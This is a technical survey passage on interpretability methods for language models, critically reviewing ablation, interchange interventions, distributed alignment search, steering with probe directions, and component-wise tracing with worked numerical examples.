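When INLP was used to remove grammatical relations, BERT's performance fell by 85 percentage points. It fell by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although a linear probe could recover hardly anything about the relations after any of the three removals. Most of the original loss therefore came from other information that INLP had removed. Grammatical relations had seemed to matter most under INLP, but with the two more precise methods, removing the 45 parts of speech had the largest effect, lowering performance by 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE.

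The results of giving the labels back support this account. Accuracy recovered to 96.6–96.8% for every property after mean projection or LEACE, but after INLP it reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations and 92.2% for the 45 parts of speech.

The comparison with random directions is limited because removing the same number of directions can change an activation by different amounts. In the rerun, INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations. Removing that many random directions erases a 768-entry activation completely, but INLP's directions overlap, so part of the activation remains. On hidden words, the activation had a cosine of 0.50 with the original after 738 INLP directions were removed, and 0.19 after 738 random ones were. So even though INLP did no more harm than this control, that isn't evidence that BERT ignores grammatical relations.

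For mean projection, by contrast, the control is too mild. Removing its 41 directions lowered the cosine to 0.81, while removing 41 random directions lowered it only to 0.97. The larger edit may explain part of the gap between 79.5% and 94.0%. A fairer control would remove random directions until the activations had changed by the same amount.

Each result in the rerun comes from a single run, and the rerun leaves out phrase boundaries and named entities because the data were unavailable. The finding about phrase boundaries therefore still depends on INLP. This is not a serious weakness, because INLP's main fault is that it removes too much, which cannot explain why accuracy stayed the same.

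### Completeness and selectivity

A removal can fail by leaving some of the target behind or by taking other information with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two failures separately. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention has changed the target, and *selectivity* is how little it has changed everything else. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.)

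Both scores come from validation probes, which the experimenters train on separate data and apply to the edited activation. The probes output a probability for each value of a property. If a concept has k possible values and the intervention is meant to erase it, the ideal outcome is that the probe gives each value the probability 1/k. The scores are then

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(after, uniform)

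selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m,

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. The first formula applies to the target and the second to any other property.

Suppose we try to erase the information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the validation probe still gives 70% to singular and 30% to plural. The distance from 50–50 is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a probe for another noun's number moves from 90–10 to 80–20, the shift is 0.1 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.89. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.72. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if the target was fully encoded, its completeness and reliability are both zero.

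Canby and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb removed. The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They compared six methods on BERT, GPT-2 and the smallest of three Pythia models, but only three of the methods on the two larger Pythia models. INLP and a related method erase the target. The other four change it to the opposite value, one with linear projections and three by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

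Every method has a strength setting, such as the number of directions that INLP removes. Stronger settings made the change more complete but less selective, and in the final layer no method achieved perfect completeness without losing selectivity. In that layer, INLP's reliability at its best setting ranged from 0.11 on GPT-2 to 0.84 on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The gradient methods scored 0.92 to 0.98 on every model except BERT. On BERT they scored 0.51 to 0.55, while the linear rewriting method scored 0.84. In earlier layers, the gradient methods were more reliable than the linear ones in all five models, except in the last few layers of BERT.

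Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. Their experiment supports this for rewriting a value but not for erasing one, because none of the three nonlinear methods they tested erases. They also did not test mean projection or LEACE. The scores depend on the validation probes too, because any trace of the target that the probes miss is counted as removed. A follow-up, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. It reports that its own method, HDMI, achieves perfect completeness and is usually more reliable than the linear rewriting method and two of the gradient methods.

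### When an effect is only damage

An edit can break a model even when it removes no information about the input. Suppose a model outputs x·g, where g equals 1 on every input. Because g is always 1, it carries no information about x, but setting it to 0 makes every output 0.

Setting a signal to its average avoids this mistake. If m is the average of w·h over many inputs, the edit becomes h' = h − w(w·h − m), which removes the variation along w and keeps the signal at its usual level. In the example, the average of g is 1, so the edit changes nothing. The edited activation can still be unusual, because the average may not fit the other signals present on a given input.

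The pattern of errors also helps to show whether an edit changed a signal the model uses or damaged the model more generally. Canby and colleagues asked BERT to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which it did correctly 98.6% of the time. General damage should push accuracy towards 50%. At sufficient strength, the rewriting methods reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so BERT must have been choosing the wrong form systematically. This is much better evidence than a fall to 50% that the edit changed the grammatical number BERT was using.

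Similarly, when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran amnesic probing and removed information about the 12 parts of speech with mean projection or LEACE, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. INLP lowered accuracy on determiners by 79 points and on verbs by 10. A loss concentrated in a few kinds of word is harder to attribute to general damage, although the sample in this comparison appears to be small.

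### When removal has no effect

A model can also use a signal whose removal doesn't change its output. Suppose a model holds two copies, h1 and h2, of a signal that is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for all others, and outputs the larger of the two, max(h1, h2). On a positive review, setting either copy to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other copy is still 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Removing one copy at a time therefore makes each seem irrelevant, even though the output depends only on these two copies.

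In the three-signal model, by contrast, removing h2 together with h1 changes the output no more than removing h1 alone. Joint removal can therefore distinguish a backup copy from a signal that the model never uses. But testing every pair among 1,000 signals takes 499,500 ablations, and if a signal had three copies, removing any two would still leave one for the model to use.

Mean projection removes both copies of the signal at once if they are in the same activation. It misses copies at other token positions and copies that later layers recompute from information elsewhere.

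Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, changed individual neurons to study how language models recall facts. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. An experimenter usually has to change many neurons before the answer becomes wrong, so a small effect from changing one neuron is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

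### Truth probes and a scholar of 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a readout closely followed a model's answers, but removing it had little effect. Truth probes score whether a model represents a statement as true, and some researchers hope to use them to detect lies. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then endorsed between 41% and 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true under the persona.

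If the answers depended on the truth directions, removing these directions should have brought the answers back towards normal, but doing so reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For a model that went from endorsing 3% of the falsehoods to endorsing 89%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave it endorsing about 78%. Ghosh also tested a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's score correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when Ghosh induced the persona by fine-tuning a small set of added weights.

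Ghosh concludes that the persona changes some other feature at the answer position, and that this feature produces the answer. The probe's score and the answer would then agree because the persona affects both. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. The earlier study *Cognitive Dissonance* also describes probes and model outputs as partly separate ways of making a prediction, and found that combining them gave complementary results.

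Redundancy could explain a small effect. If the model encodes its judgement of whether a statement is true in several places, removing it from one of them would change the answer little, even though the answer depends on it. Testing for this requires removing the truth directions at all the relevant layers and positions together.

The removal may also have been incomplete. Ghosh used only linear probes, so the model could encode the verdict in a form those probes cannot detect. The model could also use linear directions other than the ones removed, since the experiments with contrast-consistent search found many that separate true answers from false ones.

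It is also unclear what the probes measure when the model adopts a persona. A score that rises for the scholar's beliefs may reflect what the model takes to be true in that context, or only what the character would say. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, from June 2026, addresses part of this problem by comparing statements that people of the persona's era believed with statements on the same topics that they rejected. All of the statements are false by present-day standards, so present-day truth cannot explain a difference in probe scores between the two groups. The difference could still come from either the model's belief or its expectation of what the character would endorse.

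## Changing a signal by swapping or steering

When researchers ablate a signal, they can usually predict only that performance will get worse, which general damage can also cause. Changing the signal's value allows a more specific prediction, because the signal's label implies what the new answer should be. For example, if a signal carries the start date of a period, changing it from March 15th to April 15th should make the model's answer for the length of the period 31 days shorter.

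Researchers change a signal's value in two main ways. An interchange intervention replaces it with the signal's value from a run on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, and the researcher chooses the multiple.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to decide whether both are true. It computes

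h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is positive. It is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose we think that h1 carries the first input and h2 the second.

To test this, we take a base input where only x2 is true and a source input where both are true. The base run gives h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94, and the source run gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. We rerun the network on the base input, but replace h1 with its source value, 0.60. If h1 carries the first input, the network should now behave as if both inputs were true. Its output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means "false", so the hypothesis fails on this pair.

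*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs of base and source inputs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the answer the hypothesis predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the proposed algorithm. Here, swapping h1 gives the predicted answer on 15 of the 16 pairs, or 94%.

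That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the hypothesis predicts no change on 12 of the 16 pairs, so an unedited network would score 75%. The swap succeeds on three of the four pairs where the answer should change. A score is therefore easier to interpret when it is reported with the unedited network's score, or when it covers only the pairs where the answer should change.

The hypothesis fails because it assigns each input to a single number, while the network keeps the two inputs separate along directions that mix h1 and h2. The combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 exactly, and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 equals x2. If we swap the first combination instead of h1, the edited activation for our pair becomes (0.60, 1.28), the output is 0.08, and the network answers "true". This swap gives the predicted answer on all 16 pairs.

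### Learning which subspace to swap

Nobody knows the right combinations in advance for a language model with thousands of entries per activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns them. It looks for k directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and collects them as the rows of a matrix U. Together they span a k-dimensional subspace. For a base activation h_b and a source activation h_s, the swap is

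h' = h_b − UᵀU·h_b + UᵀU·h_s.

The first two terms remove the base activation's component in the subspace, as in ablation, and the third puts the source's component in its place. DAS then adjusts U by gradient descent to minimise

L(U) = average over pairs of −log p(y* | h'),

where y* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, and p is the probability that the model gives to y* when it continues from h'. The model's own weights stay fixed.

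In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) applied this to short texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They hypothesised that a small subspace marks which context the model should take the colour from. They trained the subspace so that, after a swap, the model gives the colour that belongs to the source's context. Four or fewer dimensions were enough to control which colour the model named.

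In the original method, the researcher has to choose k, the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns this number. It gives each rotated dimension a learned weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of that dimension to swap.

A perfect score does not prove that a subspace represents the variable it is labeled with. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of sentences that differed in a single word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that scored 100% when tested as a representation of the relation between the two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace could be split into a representation of each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a subspace that represents the two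 words can score as well as one that represents their relation.

In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and judged whether both pairs or neither pair contained equal items. DAS again scored 100%, for subspaces that carried "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal". Geiger and colleagues could not split these subspaces into representations of the individual items, so the evidence for the labels is better here.

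### When a successful swap misleads

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that normally has no effect on the output. Suppose an activation has three entries, a, b and c, and the input x is +1 or −1. Entry a equals x, but later layers don't use it. Entry b is 0 on every input. Entry c equals x, and the output is c + 3b. On every real input, the output is x and comes entirely from c.

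Now we swap along the diagonal between a and b, which is the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. The base run has x = −1 and activation (−1, 0, −1), and the source run has x = +1 and activation (1, 0, 1). The swap produces (0, 1, −1), so the output is −1 + 3 = 2, which has the same sign as the source output. The signs match on every pair, so the swap gets a perfect score. But b never varies on real inputs, and later layers never use a. The swap turned a difference in a, which has no effect on the output, into a change in b, which has a large effect.

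Ablation doesn't avoid this problem. When x = +1, removing the same direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of −0.5. When x = −1, the output is +0.5. The sign is wrong on every input, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0% even though the model doesn't use the removed direction.

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem as an interpretability illusion and gave examples from language models. Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied that the definition is too broad. They argued that in a distributed representation, even a good direction often has a component that later layers ignore, so having one is not a fault. They also attributed the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

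The reply is right that an ignored component is harmless in itself. The problem in the three-entry example is that the other component, b, is the same in both runs. One way to check for this is to swap only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the example, swapping b alone replaces 0 with 0 and changes nothing. If the model used the direction, this part would differ between the two runs and the swap would still work.

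Grant and colleagues generalise the concern in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), arguing that common interventions often create activations that the model would not produce on real inputs. This is harmless if the unnatural part cannot affect behaviour, but not if it activates normally dormant pathways, like b. They address this by adding a training term that keeps edited activations close to natural ones.

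Some swaps produce activations that the network never produces on its own, while others don't. In the network with two inputs, the four possible inputs produce only four activations. Copying h1 gave (0.60, 0.94), which is not one of them, while swapping the correct combination gave (0.60, 1.28), which the network also produces when both inputs are true. A researcher can make a similar comparison in a language model by measuring how far edited activations lie from real ones.

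Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2025. DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace, which the underlying theory does not require. They proved that if any invertible map between activations and variables is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under mild assumptions. A flexible enough map can determine the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the predicted answer itself, and produce an edited activation that makes the network output that answer. The score then reflects what the map can compute, just as a large probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned.

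Steele and colleagues reply to this objection with three precautions. They allow only linear subspaces, compare the result with random subspaces, and test predictions that the training did not cover. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also controlled the others, including paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. Testing beyond the training data is the most important precaution, because a four-dimensional subspace of an activation with 2,000 entries has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, and Steele and colleagues trained on only 160 to 240 items. Success on the training pairs alone would therefore mean little.

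### A date probe and a damaging subspace

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report one of the largest gaps between a readable signal and an influential one. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. The model answered 42% correctly. A linear probe at layer 1 explained 98% of the variation in a date's position in the year, but removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing a learned four-dimensional subspace at the same layer lowered accuracy to 0%, and removing a learned two-dimensional one lowered it to 4%.

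They then measured the angle between the probe's subspace and the learned one. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is k/d, which corresponds to an angle of roughly

arccos √(k/d) = arccos √(2/2304) ≈ 88.3°

for k = 2 and the 2,304 entries of Gemma's activations. The measured angle was also about 88°. Fadnavis and colleagues call it the readout-mediator angle and conclude that the probe reads a direction the model doesn't compute with. They found similar results in three other models, and in Gemma on addition and on movement along a number line.

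The paper concludes that the model does not use the probe's directions but does use the learned ones. The second claim depends on the method used to find the learned subspace. The paper calls this method DAS, but it involved no source input and no swap. It looked for directions whose removal changed the loss on date questions, where the loss is −log of the probability the model gives the correct answer.

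The paper mainly describes the search as minimising this loss, which would find directions that the model can do without. However, the reported final values are negative (−71.1 for two dimensions and −105.3 for four), and −log of a probability can't be negative. The values make sense only if the search maximised the loss, and an appendix does describe it as "ablation-maximising". The search therefore found the most damaging subspace it could, which isn't necessarily the one that carries the duration.

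The size of the damage supports this reading. Removing all four dimensions raised the loss by 68.8, which divides the probability of the correct answer by about 10³⁰. A model that had lost only the date information, and assigned equal probability to 365 possible answers, would have a loss of 5.9. After the removal, Gemma's answers no longer began with a number. The three-entry example shows the same pattern on a small scale, because removing an unused direction there does more harm than removing x would.

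The damage did not extend to every task. Accuracy did not change on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, but it fell by 10 points on 80 subtraction questions. On date questions with a different wording, it fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. The learned directions therefore have some special connection with date questions. That connection could be with the calculation, but it could also be with the form of the question, since the sparse features closest to the subspace at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be".

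A real DAS experiment could separate these explanations. The base question might ask for the number of days from March 15th to June 22nd (99), and the source question for the number from April 15th to June 22nd (68). If a subspace carries the start date, swapping in its value from the source question should change the answer from 99 to 68. A swap that only destroyed the model's ability to produce a number would not give 68.

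The choice of layer also matters. Fadnavis and colleagues edited layer 1 because the probe did best there, not because the model calculates durations there. Attribution patching, which estimates how much each component affects the answer, gave its highest score at layer 24 (1.90) and a very low one at layer 1 (0.14). They argue that changes at layer 1 carry through to later layers. That explains how an early edit can disrupt the answer, but an early edit with no effect is harder to interpret. The edit appears to apply only at the position just before the answer, so later layers could still read the dates from their positions in the question.

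They also compared probes from all 26 layers with the learned subspace and found angles close to 89° at every layer. But they learned that subspace only at layer 1, so the comparison can't show whether a probe at layer 24 matches what the model uses at layer 24.

### What an angle near 90° means

In a space with thousands of dimensions, we should expect two directions to be nearly at right angles unless something forces them to align. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Signals that carry the same information can also be at right angles, as h1 and h2 are in the three-signal model. The date probes all read the same thing, but the median squared cosine between the probe at layer 1 and the probes at other layers was 0.003, which corresponds to an angle of about 87°.

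Other results from the same study show that the angle does not predict the effect of removing a subspace. The table lists several other four-dimensional subspaces at layer 1, with each one's angle to the learned subspace and the accuracy lost when Fadnavis and colleagues removed it.

| Subspace removed | Angle to the learned subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 88° | 0.04 |
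| Date probe | 88° | 0.6 |
| LEACE, for the date | 87° | −1.0 |
| Mean projection, for the date | 87° | 18.5 |
| Four directions of greatest variation | 87° | 18.5 |
| Learned subspace | 0° | 42.0 |

The directions of greatest variation are about as far from the learned subspace as the date probe is, but removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. Mean projection, which is meant to erase the date, lowered it just as much. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that linear methods for removing the date don't affect the calculation.

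Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a subspace nearly at right angles to the one the model uses can have only a small effect. The proof assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but their measurements show that most of the variation between dates lies in about 12 of the 2,304 directions. The random control is also too mild, as it was for mean projection in BERT, because removing the learned subspace took out 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for random subspaces and 3% for the probe.

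The study gives fair evidence that Gemma doesn't need the probe's directions at layer 1 to answer date questions. It does not show which directions the model uses instead, and the angle adds little evidence beyond the ablation result.

### Steering and the size of the edit

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the strength. If v carries a concept and the model uses it, a positive α should push behaviour one way and a negative α the other. In a swap, the source run determines how far to move the signal, but in steering the researcher has to choose α. If the edit is too small, it will have no effect even if the model uses the signal, and if it is too large, it can stop the model working properly.

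In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested when probe directions become effective for steering during training. The experiments used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight training checkpoints of each. At every size, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards (AUROC of at least 0.990). Xun then added the probe direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the best alternative. Xun compared this with the effect of random directions of the same length.

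In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. Four of the other five effects were negative (the edit pushed the model away from the correct answer), and all four came from the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive and came from the largest model at step 8,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the single positive result means little. The four negative results are more suggestive of a real effect because they have the same sign and occur close together.

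Xun concludes that a concept becomes readable long before it becomes useful for control, and that larger models don't close the gap. But the size of the edits makes this result hard to interpret. In the largest model, the activation's component along the probe direction typically had size 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length 1 is therefore about 26 times the natural value at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. If the two classes lay at +2.16 and −2.16, moving an activation from one to the other would take an edit of length 4.3.

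Xun replies that the response was flat at every edit strength tried, including stronger ones. But the paper does not list those strengths, so we can't tell whether any came close to the natural difference between the classes.

The measurements may also have been too coarse. The largest effect of a unit edit in the experiment was 0.016 logits. The typical random effect, which Xun uses as the limit of what the method can detect, was 0.029 for the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 for the largest. At these two sizes, the results can't distinguish a small effect from none.

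A null result at step 1,000 also doesn't show that the model left a potentially usable signal unused, because there was little behaviour to steer. At that step, the models for which Xun gives figures could barely distinguish their own correct answers from their incorrect ones, with AUROCs between 0.524 and 0.647. The probe may have been detecting only the words of the prompt. Fadnavis and colleagues found that a probe on an untrained Pythia model already explained 95.6% of the variation in dates.

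The results from the end of training are more informative. The AUROC of the model with 2.8 billion parameters had reached 0.968 by then, and steering still had no detectable effect. Xun attributes this to the component along the probe direction growing up to 57-fold during training while its effect stays below 0.11% of its size. But that percentage divides a change in logits by the length of an activation component, which has different units. The edit also stays the same length while the component grows, so the percentage would tend to fall even if the model's use of the direction did not change.

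### Probe directions that do steer

Larger edits have produced clear effects. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether language models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models four kinds of yes-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They used the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, at the last token before the reasoning, as a probe direction. It predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models benefit most from reasoning.

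They then added the probe direction at every token the model generated and counted how often correct answers changed. The probe direction flipped answers more often than random directions of the same length at right angles to it. Random directions also changed many answers, but their flip rate levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-no question. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the study, reports that the probe direction flipped more than half the answers. The gap between the probe and random directions was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions had less effect on them.

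The steered models' written reasoning is further evidence against general damage. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" supported its new answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Incoherent reasoning became more common as the edits grew stronger.

These edits were very large. They moved the activation at every token by α times the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages, and the smallest α was 2. By contrast, Xun's unit edit was less than half the natural component in the largest model at the end of training. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and they would be easier to compare if both reported the size of their edits relative to the natural gap between the classes.

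Cox and colleagues read the direction before the model began reasoning but changed the activations during the reasoning. Their experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model reasons, but it also leaves open whether the direction's earlier value had already determined the answer. A swap at the last token before the reasoning would test that more directly. When they repeated the experiment on a model trained specifically for reasoning, steering changed few answers.

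*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared several probe directions for the same outcome, whether a model follows the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. For example, the developer might ask for output in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user. Probes could predict which side it would follow with up to 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts.

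To steer the model, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised the share of responses that followed the developer from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, the share was 39.5% with the average and between 11% and 26% with the individual probes' directions. The direction that best separated the two outcomes gave a share of only 15.6%.

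Averaging may help because each probe picks up some details of its own conflict, which largely cancel out in the average. The effect was still uneven. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which instruction comes from the developer, and in two of the eight cases the developer's instruction hardly ever won. The experiment covers only one model and four conflicts.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also checked the quality of the text. With one direction, 27.6% of responses seemed to follow the developer, but 98.3% of all responses were repetitive loops. They therefore excluded broken responses from their results, including the figures above.

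A random direction may be too easy a comparison, even when the output remains coherent. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests a chess model with 270 million parameters. A piece is pinned when moving it would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe could detect whether a position contained a pin, and changing the activations along the pin direction changed the model's evaluation of the position. But a nearly perpendicular direction, for the more general case of a king in line with an attacking piece, had a larger effect at the same strength, so the effect wasn't specific to pins. The model's recommended move also rarely changed, so the test gives some evidence that the model uses the pin direction to evaluate positions, but little that it uses it to choose moves.

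### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the layer where the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. The model splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an additional token. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied the activation of the remaining object from the first run into the second.

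In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the image still contained one object. Yet probes could recover the count from these tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the tokens no longer changed the answer. The count could be read from the answer token by the middle layers, but swapping that token had the expected effect only in the final layers.

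This is probably because the middle layers are still moving information from the object tokens to the answer token. Afterward, the count can still be read out from the object tokens, but the model no longer uses it. But copying a whole activation moves everything in it, so the experiment doesn't show that the object tokens carry a count. In images with more objects, swapping a single token often changed the answer without producing the full number. Each token may hold a partial count, which a probe for the total would miss.

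Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found a similar mismatch for emotions in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read emotions best at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers. Adding the direction for joy there had no more effect than adding a random direction. Adding it at four earlier layers at once raised a separate classifier's average probability of joy in the generated text by 0.55.

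Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares edits at four layers with an edit at one. Editing layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, compared with 0.02 at layer 27. With 30 prompts, the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. The best layers for reading and steering were also in the opposite order in one of the three models they studied. Late layers are poor places to steer in any case, because few computations follow that could respond to the edit. So a null result at the layer where a probe works best, like those for the date probe in Gemma and the joy direction here, doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept at another layer.

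## Tracing where a signal comes from

Swapping and steering test what the model does with an activation after computing it. Tracing works backward from a probe's score to the tokens and components that produced it.

### Splitting a score by component

The simplest trace needs only addition. The residual stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all components so far, which *From Concepts to Components* (2025) breaks down by attention head and by multi-layer perceptron (MLP). A linear probe's score splits in the same way, into one contribution w·c for each component output c. For a toxicity probe whose constant is zero, the score of one comment might look like this:

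| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 |
| One attention head | 1.2 |
| One MLP layer | 3.0 |
| All other components | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Direct logit attribution, described in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), uses the same arithmetic to explain outputs, but replaces w with the direction that raises a chosen token's logit. The model rescales the residual stream before it computes logits, so the split is exact only if we hold the scaling factor fixed. A probe on the raw residual stream doesn't have this problem.

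A large contribution does not always explain why one text scores higher than another. If the MLP layer adds 3.0 to the scores of both toxic and harmless comments, it does not help separate them. An attention head that adds 1.2 to toxic comments and nothing to harmless ones contributes more to the difference between their scores. Comparing each contribution with its average on texts without the concept helps identify such components.

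Contributions can also cancel, so the 0.3 from "all other components" could be the sum of +4.0 and −3.7. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured such cancellation for output logits in 18 language models. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net total. Counting components by the absolute size of their contributions made a single prediction seem to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 of them, while measuring against the net total reduced the count to dozens. In the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 of about 46,000 components, as Oskin defines them, accounted for 90% of a prediction.

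Part of that reduction is arithmetic. Opposing contributions in the main model were 20 times the net total, so supporting ones were 21 times. The strongest supporting contributions therefore add up to 90% of the net total with only about 4% of all the support. Oskin's removal tests are better evidence that few components matter. The model still produced the same token when Oskin kept eight components at that position and set all the others to zero. With eight random components, it did not do so on any of the 115 predictions tested.

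Removal tests can disagree with the split because components depend on one another. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a head adds 1.2 along the probe's direction, and a later layer subtracts 1.2 in response. The split lists two sizeable contributions, but removing the head removes both and leaves the score unchanged. The split can also understate a head's effect. If the MLP layer adds its 3.0 only in response to the head's output, removing the head lowers the score by 4.2, although the split attributes only 1.2 to it.

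### Where a concept forms and where it is carried along

Because layers add to the residual stream without replacing it, a concept that the model writes at layer 5 can still be readable at layer 20, even if no layer in between uses it. High probe accuracy at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence of where the concept came from. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticises the habit of probing every layer and reporting the best one, because it confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it. It proposes following the concept's direction from layer to layer and picking the layer where the direction settles. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined, the best layer for reading differed from the layer where deleting the probe direction did the most damage.

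A more direct way to find where a concept forms is to probe what each layer adds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its classifiers on the difference

Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l,

where h_l is the residual stream that enters layer l. The subtraction takes away much of the information that was already there. It does not take away everything, because a layer can write out again what it has just read. Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the activation it received. A probe may therefore succeed on Δ_l even though layer l only repeated or rescaled an older signal.

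Two methods look for this kind of repetition. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) compares a sparse feature with features in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. If the feature matches only the previous residual stream, the model has probably carried it along. If it matches a module's output but not the previous stream, that module has probably created it. A match with both suggests that the module processed an existing feature. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) learns a linear map from an earlier activation to a later one and checks how well it predicts a given feature. Good predictions are consistent with the model carrying the feature forward, but they would also occur if a later layer recomputed the feature from the same information, so the method adds an ablation test.

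### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To find out why the MLP layer in the example contributed 3.0, we have to trace through the MLP itself. Splitting the score by addition no longer works there, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input. Researchers get around this with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

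MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i + b.

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is the direction in which the feature writes. The strength is a weighted sum of the input if that sum passes a threshold, and zero otherwise. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this structure to attribute each feature to earlier features, including those whose influence passes through attention heads.

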